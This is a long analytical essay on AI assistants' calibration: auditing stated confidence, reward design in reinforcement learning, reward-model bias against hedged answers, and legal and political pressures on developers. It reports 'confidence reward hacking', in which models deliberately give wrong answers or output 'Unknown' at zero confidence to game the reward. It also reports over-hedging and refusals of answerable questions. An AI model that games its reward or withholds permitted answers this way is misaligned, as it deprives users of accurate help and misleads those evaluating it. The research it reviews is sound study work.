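In a second study, two teams of about a dozen strong forecasters estimated in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect American deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83), but that doesn't show the rankings were accurate. The forecasters' median estimate of total deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the difference at only about 15% on average.

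Auditors could apply the same idea to AI models. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) had a small model estimate how likely another model's answer was, before and after being given the answer under test. The more the tested answer improved the estimate, the higher it scored. This method penalised deception by models much larger than the one making the estimates. In contrast, models simply asked to judge the answers did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

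The researchers used 37,079 questions with known answers, which they hid from the scoring method and used only to check its results. They did not test it on questions that experts dispute. Their proofs also do not cover collusion, and models may cause the same problem without colluding. If several assistants learned the same misconception from the same web pages, one assistant's error would predict the others' answers very well.

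### Checking that the probabilities fit together

Even if nobody knows whether a claim is true, an auditor can catch an assistant contradicting itself. Paleka and colleagues put logically related questions to language models and measured how badly the answers clashed. One of their measures is the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the stated probabilities. If an assistant gives a claim probability a and its negation probability b, the measure is

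−2 ln[√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)],

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. An assistant that gave 60% to a laboratory origin and 60% to its negation would score about 0.04, four times the level that the researchers count as a failure.

An assistant that says "50%" to everything passes seven of the researchers' ten checks. Its probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 100%, and its answer stays the same when the auditor rephrases the question. It fails where probabilities have to multiply or add up across separate possibilities. For example, if one claim has a 50% chance of being true, and a second has a 50% chance given the first, the chance that both are true is 25%, but the assistant says 50%. An auditor looking for uniform hedging should therefore use checks of this kind, or ask about three or more mutually exclusive explanations, since three answers of "50%" would add up to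 150%.

Across the models tested, more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including the one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were poor predictors of accuracy. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more coherent, the forecasts improved only on the checks used in the adjustment and did not become more accurate. Coherence is thus more useful as a warning sign than as a target, since someone with false beliefs can still have perfectly coherent probabilities.

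### Experts who could say "I don't know"

All these methods score an answer by whether it was right, or by some substitute for that. *I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2018) suggests instead checking whether anyone could have answered the question.

In their model, a decision-maker asks an expert a yes-or-no question that may be unanswerable. A competent expert learns the answer or realises that the question is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns neither the answer nor whether the question is answerable. The decision-maker hears the reply, acts on it, and later judges how likely the expert is to be competent. In the first version of the model, experts care only about that judgment.

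Suppose half of the experts are competent, 40% of the questions are answerable, and the answer is "yes" 60% of the time. To test whether it could be stable for every expert who doesn't know the answer to say so, the table shows the average probability of competence that the decision-maker would assign to an uninformed expert if they expected such honesty.

| What the decision-maker checks | Expert | Says "I don't know" | Guesses "yes" |
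|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer was right | Either kind | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Whether it was right and whether the question was answerable | Competent | 0.50 | 0 |
| Whether it was right and whether the question was answerable | Incompetent | 0.30 | 0.24 |

If the decision-maker checks only whether answers were right, an expert who admits ignorance looks worse than average, because incompetent experts are ignorant more often. He therefore does better by guessing. He has a 0.6 chance of guessing right, which would convince the decision-maker that he is competent. If he guesses wrong, the decision-maker learns only that he didn't know and puts the probability that he is competent at 0.375, the same as if he had admitted ignorance. Guessing therefore gives him an average perceived probability of competence of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.75, compared with 0.375 for admitting ignorance.

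Backus and Little assume that a decision-maker cannot credibly deter guessing by threatening to treat every wrong answer as proof of incompetence. They reason that a competent expert with an unanswerable question is in the same position as an incompetent one and has the same reason to guess. Their result that checking correctness never produces honesty depends on this assumption. Without it, honesty is sometimes possible, though not with the numbers here, because a guess would average 0.6 even if it earned nothing when wrong.

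Suppose the decision-maker also finds out whether the question was answerable. A competent expert who says "I don't know" can then expect to be excused, while a guess would reveal that he answered an unanswerable question. An incompetent expert can't tell which questions are safe to guess on. If he guesses "yes", he looks competent only if the question was answerable and the answer was yes, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so he does better to admit that he doesn't know.

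This doesn't always work as well. If 70% of questions were answerable, an incompetent expert would gain by guessing at least some of the time, although competent ones could still be honest. Checking only whether questions are answerable is also less effective. Experts who know the answer then have no reason to give it unless they care at least slightly about the decision itself. If they do, and the original numbers hold, competent experts are honest and incompetent ones admit ignorance 80% of the time.

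In Backus and Little's model, experts gain by pretending to know, and nobody fears blame for a confident error. But checking whether a question was answerable would also catch an expert who hedges. When experts are honest, a decision-maker who hears "I don't know" and then learns that the question was answerable concludes that the expert is incompetent. The check therefore discourages both bluffing when the evidence is poor and hedging when it is good.

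### Judging what the evidence allowed

An auditor of AI answers therefore has to establish what was true and also judge how much the evidence allowed anyone to say. Backus and Little compare the second task to the work of referees at economics journals, who mostly ask whether a study's design could reveal the quantity in question rather than whether the estimate is correct.

Evidence varies in strength, so reviewers should give a range of reasonable credences instead of calling a question answerable or unanswerable. They should do this before anyone knows the outcome and without seeing the assistants' answers. On the 100 disputed claims, they might allow 85–95% for the half with strong evidence and 50–70% for the half with weak evidence. If readers take an assistant's answers to mean 50% on every claim, the assistant is within the range on the weak claims and 35 points below it on the strong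 ones. The auditor can report that shortfall even if nobody settles the claims.

The method can be used to score answers about the origin of COVID-19. If reviewers from opposing camps accepted any probability from 30% to 70% for a laboratory leak, an assistant that said "about 50%" and explained its reasoning would not be hedging.

Reviewers may themselves fear blame and write ranges so wide that no answer falls outside them. To discourage this, the auditor can also ask each reviewer for a single best probability, include some claims that will soon be settled, and score the reviewers on those. Their ranges may also become another consensus for assistants to repeat. Developers should be able to submit evidence that the reviewers overlooked, and the reviewers should have to explain in writing why it does or doesn't change the range.

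### From settled claims to open ones

An assistant that does well on hundreds of settled claims has shown that it can match its confidence to the evidence in at least some cases, but it might do worse on open questions. It may have memorised the settled answers, and the evidence on open questions is usually thinner and more contradictory. Also, if the developer can guess which questions an auditor is able to check, it can train the assistant to be frank on those and vague on the rest.

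We learn more from a poor score than from a good one. If an assistant hedges on whether fraud decided the 2020 election, despite strong evidence that it didn't, we have little reason to expect it to be frank about an ongoing scandal. We can also compare its answers to matched settled questions, one controversial and one not. If it shades its answers only on the controversial ones, we should expect similar shading on open questions.

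The most direct test of transfer is to record answers to open questions now and wait for some to be settled. An honest assistant's probabilities imply an expected average Brier score, such as 0.165 for the mixture of 90% and 60% answers in the 100-claim example. A much higher average would show that its confidence didn't transfer. A much lower one would suggest that it knew more than it said, provided there were enough independent claims to rule out luck.

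Even this test covers only the open questions that somebody eventually settles, and those are likely to be the easier ones. It doesn't cover questions of value. An assistant's excellent record on the effects of abortion laws would give us no reason to defer to it on whether abortion is wrong.

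## Training a model on the score

A developer can use a score to train a model as well as to grade it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a number called the reward. The program then adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rewarded ones more likely.

For questions with checkable answers, developers usually set the reward at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Like accuracy tests, this encourages guessing. It also doesn't reward the model for stating its confidence honestly, because a correct answer earns 1 whether the model gives it a 5% or 100% chance of being right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model this way and then asked how confident it was in its answers. It stated 90% or more for almost every answer, but only 63% were right.

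### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. The model states an answer and a confidence q, its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between q and that number. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

If an answer has a chance p of being correct, the expected reward is

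p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)².

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model gets its highest expected score by stating its true chance of being right. That score is p², which is 0.81 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right and 0.36 for one with a 60% chance. Answers that are more likely to be right still have higher expected scores, so the model gains nothing by giving up accuracy for calibration.

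Training has to reward correctness as well as calibration, just as a test of stated confidence has to give credit for right answers. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the combined reward from the average score on a test that varies the penalty for an error. The reward and the average differ only by a scale factor and an added constant.

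### What the training changed

The main experiment used HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. For each of 20,000 training questions, the researchers removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so that the model would train on both strong and weak evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and tested it on 1,000 HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present. They also tested it on six question sets not used in training, which covered trivia, obscure facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

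In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.50 is no better than chance.

| Questions | Reward used in training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
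|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar sets | None (untrained) | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Unfamiliar sets | Correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar sets | Correctness and Brier | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than one percentage point, well within the margin of error, and nearly eliminated the calibration error. The Brier score was 0.37 for the correctness-only model and 0.21 for the new one, but a model that gave every answer 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore came from lowering confidence on all answers, and the gain in discrimination was smaller than it looks.

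The results were similar for a model trained on 15,000 mathematics problems. Its calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26, and its accuracy was almost the same. On HotpotQA, the method reduced the calibration error of another small model, OLMo-2, from 0.38 to 0.09, but it reduced the error of the newer Qwen3-8B only from 0.36 to 0.23.

Part of the gain might have come from the instructions, which asked the model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. Damani and colleagues checked this by giving the same instructions to the correctness-only model, whose error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the new reward still had an error of 0.09 when they told it to skip the analysis. Rewarding refusals was much less effective than the new reward. A model that earned 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for an error had a calibration error of 0.31, perhaps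 because it only had to learn whether its chance of being right was above 50%.

Results on unfamiliar questions varied widely around the average. Asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, both trained models named the wrong person, but the correctness-only model reported 100% confidence and the model trained with the new reward reported 25%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of easy questions, the new reward made calibration worse. The model got 91% of the answers right but had a calibration error of 0.30, compared with 0.09 for the correctness-only model. Because only 9% of its answers were wrong, overstated confidence can account for at most 0.09 of that error, so most of it must come from understated confidence. The model was trained on questions with missing evidence and may have stayed cautious on questions that didn't call for it. The correctness-only model did well here because it was nearly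 certain of every answer and was usually right.

So training on a proper score can itself produce over-hedging on questions unlike those used in training.

### Why the log score can fail

Suppose a developer replaces the Brier score with the log score. A correct answer now earns 1 + ln q, and a wrong one earns ln(1 − q). An honest statement of confidence is still best for any given answer, and the expected reward is then

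p − H(p), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

H is the entropy of p, a measure of uncertainty that is largest when p is 50%. The expected reward is negative when p is below about 0.65, but an answer that is certainly false, given with 0% confidence, earns 0. A model that is 60% sure of its best answer would therefore do better to give an answer it knows is false and report 0% confidence.

Doubling the weight of the Brier score causes a milder version of the same problem, since the expected reward becomes 2p² − p, which is negative when p is below 50%.

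| Chance that the best answer is right | Correctness and Brier | Correctness and double Brier | Correctness and log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 0% (knowingly false) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The log reward in effect sets a commitment threshold of 65%, and the doubled Brier reward sets one of 50%. On a yes-or-no question, a model can't guarantee a wrong answer by reversing one that is 60% likely to be right, because the reverse still has a 40% chance of being right. But if the grading program marks "Unknown" as incorrect, the model can output that and be certain to be marked wrong. A badly weighted reward can therefore teach a model to be vague even if nobody has blamed it for an error.

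Damani and colleagues showed the failure on an artificial task. The model saw up to five random draws from a set of five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. Under the log reward, it gave the invalid answer nearly every time, so its accuracy was zero. Under the Brier reward, it kept guessing, was right 34% of the time, and had a calibration error of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, the model did not collapse this way under the log reward, and its accuracy was 59.5%.

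### Confidence reward hacking

In July 2026, Tan, Lin and colleagues showed in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that the problem also occurs on realistic questions. They call it confidence reward hacking, in which a model answers incorrectly, or declines to answer, so that its low confidence will be accurate. They tested small models on mathematics problems and on a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen paragraphs removed. Here is the accuracy of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on the HotpotQA questions.

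| Reward used in training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and log | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

The log reward reduced accuracy more than the doubled Brier reward did, as expected from its higher threshold. Both reduced accuracy proportionally more on hard questions, which suggests that the model was choosing where to give up. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell to about zero under both rewards. On the easy part of another set, where the model could get about 95% right, accuracy barely changed under either. By the end of training, some responses were just "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

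A developer who looked only at calibration would think this training had been a great success. The hacking can be avoided by reducing the weight of the log score to about 0.19. The model then has an incentive to hack only when its best answer is almost certainly wrong anyway, and Tan and colleagues saw no sign of hacking at that weight. A larger bonus for correct answers can't rule out hacking completely under the log score, because the log penalty has no upper limit.

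They also compared several rewards that give no incentive to hack but penalise overstatement and understatement differently. In theory, the model scores best under each by reporting its true chance of being right, but training is imperfect, and the remaining errors tended to be in the direction the reward penalised less. A developer worried about over-hedging should therefore avoid a reward that punishes overstatement much more than understatement. One such reward also lowered accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%, although it gave the model no incentive to answer badly. Developers therefore need to measure accuracy after training, even with a sound reward.

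### Training only the stated confidence

When a developer knows the right answers, it can also adjust a model's confidence directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that this leads to the same best result without the random variation from sampling answers. The developer needs reinforcement learning when it can observe only how the chosen answer turned out.

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a direct method. The model answers a question and begins to state its confidence. At that point it has a probability of writing each number from 0 to 100, and the training program calculates the average Brier score, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model has an 80% chance of writing "90%" and a 20% chance of writing "50%". The average is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. The program then adjusts the model to lower this average, which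 shifts probability from "90%" toward smaller numbers. The model has already given its answer, so it can't improve its score by giving a worse one.

The method needed only 2,000 training questions and about four minutes on four graphics processors. Across five sets of questions, the average calibration error fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model and from 0.44 to 0.19 for a Ministral model, but only from 0.38 to 0.29 for a Qwen model. But the Llama model's accuracy also fell, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points depending on the set.

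Of the five datasets, TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, is the closest to disputed claims. On it, the Llama model's calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.20, but its discrimination rose only from 0.54 to 0.57. Its confidence was lower overall but hardly better at separating correct answers from misconceptions. The other two models improved more on discrimination, from 0.65 to 0.69 and from 0.55 to 0.69.

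### Graders who mark down doubt

All this assumes that the developer trains only on the score. Most assistants are also trained on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a program called a reward model learns to predict which one they would prefer. If the reward model gives lower marks to answers that express doubt, this stage can undo the calibration.

Suppose a grader adds a bonus of b times the stated confidence to the reward, whether or not the answer is right. The model then maximises p² − (q − p)² + bq, and its best report is q = p + b/2, capped at 100%. If b is 0.2, it reports 70% when its credence is 60%, and 100% when its credence is 90%. If b is 0.8, it reports 100% for anything with a credence of 60% or more, so users can't tell strong claims from weak ones, just as they can't when every answer is hedged equally.

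Reward models seem to be biased against hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to some answers. When both versions of an answer were wrong, all five models significantly favoured the one without the hedge. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%. The researchers reduced the bias by finding the direction in a model's internal calculations that corresponded to hedging, then removing it. The corrected models tended to favour hedged answers on questions they got wrong and direct answers on questions they got right.

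*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews evidence that reward models score uncertain wording negatively, and takes this as a sign that the human preferences used to train them are biased against uncertainty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in human preference data.

But people don't always mark down doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) compared human and language-model graders, and found that the humans judged answers by their correctness, not their wording. Llama-3-8B accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers when they were plainly worded, but only 48% when they expressed doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the rate fell only from 95% to 92%. These models are old, but the bias that Fein and colleagues found in reward models suggests that the problem persists.

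The human results may differ because people were asked different questions. The graders in the 2024 experiment had to say whether an answer was correct, which makes it easier to ignore the tone. People asked which of two answers they prefer, usually without knowing which is right, are more like the participants in the weight-guessing experiment who never got feedback and rated confident advisers more highly. A developer could reduce the problem by removing expressions of confidence before graders see an answer, and separately scoring that confidence against whether the answer is correct.

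Like accuracy tests, such graders help counter asymmetric blame, but they may not fully offset it, because company guidelines may still require them to mark down definite answers about politics.

### Checks after training

Low calibration error isn't enough to show that training has worked. In one comparison, Damani and colleagues first trained a model for correctness, then used the Brier score to train only its analysis and stated confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.08, but its discrimination was 0.53. Its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right overall but barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The developer should therefore report calibration, discrimination, accuracy and the share of questions the model declined. A fall in accuracy or a rise in refusals can be a sign of confidence reward hacking.

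The prose also has to match the number. The reward applies to a figure the model writes in a set place, which users may never see. A model could write "60%" there and still give an answer that sounds certain. Li and colleagues tested this by asking their trained Llama model to express its uncertainty in words and having GPT-4o convert the words into probabilities. On HotpotQA, the calibration error was 0.16 with words and 0.04 with numbers. The untrained model's error with words was 0.28, so the training carried over in part. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) found that models use such phrases inconsistently from one set of questions to another, which is another reason to check the wording on several subjects. The best test is to show people the answer without the number and compare how confident they think it sounds with the number itself.

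As a last check, a developer would train the model on uncontroversial questions, then test it on claims that the evidence has settled but the public still disputes. The training should exclude whole disputes, not just the individual claims in the test, because a model trained on one claim about the 2020 American election may have learned what to say about the others. If the model's confidence is calibrated on chemistry but falls to 50% on election fraud, the training has not carried over to the questions on which developers have the most reason to hedge.

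None of these studies ran that test, and apparently nobody has published one. Damani and colleagues' unfamiliar questions included few that anyone would argue about, and TruthfulQA doesn't separate politically divisive misconceptions from others. The test might not go well, since confidence transferred poorly to CommonsenseQA even though its questions were easy and uncontroversial.

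## Changing what AI developers gain and lose by a definite answer

A developer that can train a calibrated assistant may not want to. Its choice depends on how politicians, courts, customers and users treat the company after the assistant gives a definite answer, and these groups create conflicting incentives.

### Complaints from politicians

In February 2024, people in India asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, according to news reports at the time. It gave no clear answer to a similar question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelenskyy, according to Outlook Business' *Gemini Not Always Reliable In Responding To Prompts*. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a minister of state for information technology, said the answer about Modi violated India's IT rules and several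 provisions of its criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly on the problem, and that Gemini "may not always be reliable" on current events and politics. The Tribune's *AI tool ‘not reliable’: Google; no exemption under law, says Centre* quotes the minister's reply: "Sorry, unreliable does not exempt you from law". An academic called for "heavy intervention" by the government, according to Mukherji's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India*.

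Gemini had attributed the claim that Modi is a fascist to unnamed experts rather than making it directly. This is a common way to hedge, but it did not protect Google. Whether the word fits depends partly on how one defines it, so an auditor couldn't simply mark the answer right or wrong. The complaint about unequal treatment was fairer. A developer can treat three leaders alike by describing each one's record or, more easily, by declining to discuss any of them.

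In March 2024 Google announced in India that it was restricting the election questions Gemini would answer. It had already announced similar limits in December 2023, so the row over Modi can't have been the only reason.

Google fared worse in autumn 2025, when Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, complained that Gemma, another of its models, had invented criminal allegations against her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but developers could still connect their own software to the model, according to Android Authority's *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). Google said that it had not intended Gemma for factual questions from consumers. In *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), Blackburn still called the model's "so-called 'hallucinations'" dangerous, and in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to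 the Fire* (2025), published later that month, she accused the company of failing to respond meaningfully.

Blackburn had good reason to object. Nobody should accuse a named person of a crime without very strong evidence, and here there was none. But withdrawing the model from the site also removed every correct answer it would have given there. A senator can question a company at a hearing, as Blackburn did, but users who lose a useful answer seldom complain.

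Both episodes come from the file of failures, so they can't tell us how often a definite answer about a politician brings trouble.

### Defamation and disclaimers

Defamation law gives people a remedy for false statements that damage their reputation but not for vague answers, so we might expect it to make developers cautious, at least about named people. How cautious depends on which defenses the courts accept.

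In May 2025, in the first major American ruling on defamation by a chatbot, a Georgia court accepted several of OpenAI's defenses and ruled for the company without a trial. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, had pasted parts of a legal complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then gave it a link to the complaint. ChatGPT told him that it couldn't open links, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary that falsely accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. Riehl established within an hour and a half that ChatGPT had invented the accusation, but Walters sued OpenAI.

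Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) sets out the court's three grounds. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him about the link and about its own knowledge cutoff date, and OpenAI's terms warned of errors. Second, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, let alone that it acted with "actual malice", the higher standard for public figures, which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Third, he admitted that he had suffered no harm.

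The case involved two kinds of warning, one much more useful to users than the other. ChatGPT's statement that it couldn't open the link applied to one answer and gave Riehl a reason to distrust it. The notice in OpenAI's terms was a uniform hedge that applied to every answer, including the accurate summary he got first. Goldman remarks in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that if such disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, this kind of litigation is moot. A developer would then get legal protection from a sentence that gives the user no information about the particular answer, and would gain no further protection by providing more.

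The Georgia ruling doesn't go that far, since the court also relied on Riehl's own knowledge. In *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, Tedone (2026) doubts that disclaimers will keep their weight as people come to trust AI more. Google has nevertheless relied on them. Although its AI Overviews, the summaries it shows with search results, are meant to answer questions, Google told a federal judge in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe they conveyed facts (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026).

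### The suits against Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google in Delaware over 22 statements that he says its AI tools made between August and October 2025, including claims that women had accused him of sexual assault and that he had criminal convictions. Google doesn't argue that any of these claims is true. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Adams declined to weigh Google's disclaimers yet, because nobody had established their wording or which users had seen them. Adams also distinguished the case from Walters's. Starbuck says that he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements, and that the company did nothing.

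The ruling means only that Starbuck could possibly win, which is all Delaware requires at this stage. Part of his case rests on the output of Google's AI about itself, including that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that it had a deliberate bias against people like him. Google objected that he can't call the tool's output habitually false and then rely on it. Adams let both claims stand until the two sides have exchanged evidence, but conceded that the theory of deliberate bias may be "sensational". *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) takes up that word. More such cases may follow in Delaware, which Claims Journal (2026) describes as a go-to venue for politically charged defamation suits.

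In Illinois, James Keene, an author who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews that said he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*, he had served 17 months for a marijuana offence and is claiming at least $250 million. In September 2026 a federal judge accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others and allowed Keene to amend his complaint. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he filed the new version on 14 October, accusing Google of publishing false claims until at least late September, long after he had reported them. One of the answers cited Wikipedia, but Keene says the article contained no such claim. He has not yet proved his allegations.

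In May 2026, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction forbidding Google to repeat certain false claims about two publishing companies, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. ASIS International reports that the publishers had sent a formal demand earlier that year and Google had not corrected the claims. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* reports that Google plans to appeal and says the case concerns narrow, specific errors.

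In all three disputes, the people suing say that they warned Google and that the falsehoods continued, whereas Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* counts cases where companies ignore repeated warnings among the harder ones still to come. If courts treat ignoring a warning as the main fault, developers will have a reason to correct particular falsehoods, which would be good for calibration without requiring them to be vague about anything else. But stopping an assistant from discussing a person is often easier than stopping it from saying false things about them, and either will satisfy the person's lawyers.

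The actual malice standard creates another problem because it depends on what the people responsible knew. Suppose a developer records its assistant's credence in every claim, and the assistant states as fact a claim to which it assigned a 30% probability. Opposing lawyers could use that record as evidence against the developer. This risk may discourage a cautious company from measuring calibration at all, much as the fear of criticism has discouraged intelligence agencies from keeping data on their accuracy.

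European data protection law also favours refusing to answer, though less obviously. Li, Yi and Chen (2025) argue in *Beyond Accuracy* that European rules make accuracy central to compliance and so encourage developers to optimise surface correctness. Under that law, accuracy means that personal data contain no errors. A refusal contains no errors, but an accuracy benchmark counts it as a failure, so a developer can face a law and a test that both demand "accuracy" but reward opposite behaviour. Li, Yi and Chen's proposed remedies include having models express uncertainty.

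### Governments as customers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring American agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into the model's answers. If a supplier breaks these terms and doesn't fix the violation, its contract must make it pay for removing the model. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on writing the principles into contracts.

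Read literally, the first principle comes close to requiring calibration. But the order doesn't define a score, so officials have wide discretion to call an answer they dislike untruthful. A supplier that fears losing a contract will notice that it can meet the duty to acknowledge uncertainty by saying "experts disagree", and that few officials will check whether they do. The order also names a political target, diversity programmes, which gives suppliers another reason to be careful with related topics.

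The same purchasing power could discourage unwarranted hedging if the contract treated it as a breach. An agency that buys an assistant to help its staff loses money when the assistant's answers don't state what the evidence shows, so it has a practical reason to want this term, whatever its politics.

### Users who want an answer

Refusals annoy users, who can switch to a rival. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tests ten leading chatbots on false claims circulating in the news. Its results for August 2024 and August 2025 suggest that refusals had stopped benefiting developers.

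| What the chatbots did | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |

If, as a rough approximation, the first year's answers would have stayed the same in the second, then 31 refusals per 100 questions became 14 correct answers and 17 errors. The answers the chatbots had been withholding were right only about 45% of the time, so most users were better off without them. For a user who counts a correct answer as 1 point and an error as −4, 100 questions were worth 51 − 72 = −21 points in 2024 and 65 − 140 = −75 in 2025. Even a user who weighs the two equally lost a little, going from 33 points to 30.

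The comparison has weaknesses. The false claims changed from year to year, and most of the chatbots had begun to search the web, which let them answer questions about recent news but exposed them to unreliable sites. Some prompts imitate people trying to spread falsehoods. Since every claim in the test is false, a chatbot that denied every claim would get a perfect result. NewsGuard could expose such a chatbot by mixing in surprising claims that are true.

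Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of blame makes AI developers hedge on every topic. Competition seems to have lowered the threshold for answering news questions in general, while complaints and lawsuits raise it for particular people and topics. A developer that is too bold on some questions and too timid on others could look well balanced in an average over all topics.

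### What developers say and what they measure

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, have both published rules against needless vagueness. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't specify how confident a model should be before it gives a definite answer. Thresholds of 50% and 95% both fit the ranking, so a reckless developer and a timid one could each claim to follow it.

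Anthropic's constitution, its statement of how Claude should behave, describes deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as "epistemic cowardice". It asks Claude to express calibrated confidence even when that conflicts with an official body's position, but by default to keep its own opinions on contested moral questions, such as abortion, to itself. Treating factual and moral questions differently is right in principle, since evidence can settle facts but not values, though a company afraid of controversy could protect itself by classifying a factual dispute as a moral one.

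Both companies have also tested their models for political bias, but the tests only partly match the rules. In October 2025 OpenAI published an evaluation that counts unjustified refusals on political topics as bias, along with faults such as covering only one side. Anthropic's evaluation, from November 2025, gives a model paired requests from opposite political sides and compares the quality of the responses. It separately measures refusals and how often responses acknowledge opposing views through caveats or expressions of uncertainty.

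These tests would detect an assistant that won't discuss immigration or that helps only the left, but they would miss one that calls every factual dispute "complicated", because it treats both sides alike and doesn't refuse. It might score very well on Anthropic's measure of opposing views. To find the fault, a grader has to know which caveats the evidence supports, and an evaluation of political balance doesn't include that information. A developer could add it by including some settled factual claims in the paired requests and scoring the confidence of the answers.

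### How much each remedy could move the threshold

Suppose a developer gets 19 points of blame for each error and 1 point of credit for each correct answer, while its users want a definite answer whenever it is at least 80% likely to be correct. With blame B, credit C and a penalty d for each vague answer, the developer does better by giving a definite answer when its probability of being correct is above (B − d)/(B + C). The invented figures below show how the remedies compare.

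| Change | B | C | d | Developer's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 1 | 0 | 95% |
| Halve the blame for errors | 9.5 | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Raise the credit for correct answers | 19 | 4 | 0 | 83% |
| Charge for vague answers | 19 | 1 | 3 | 80% |
| All of these | 9.5 | 4 | 3 | 48% |

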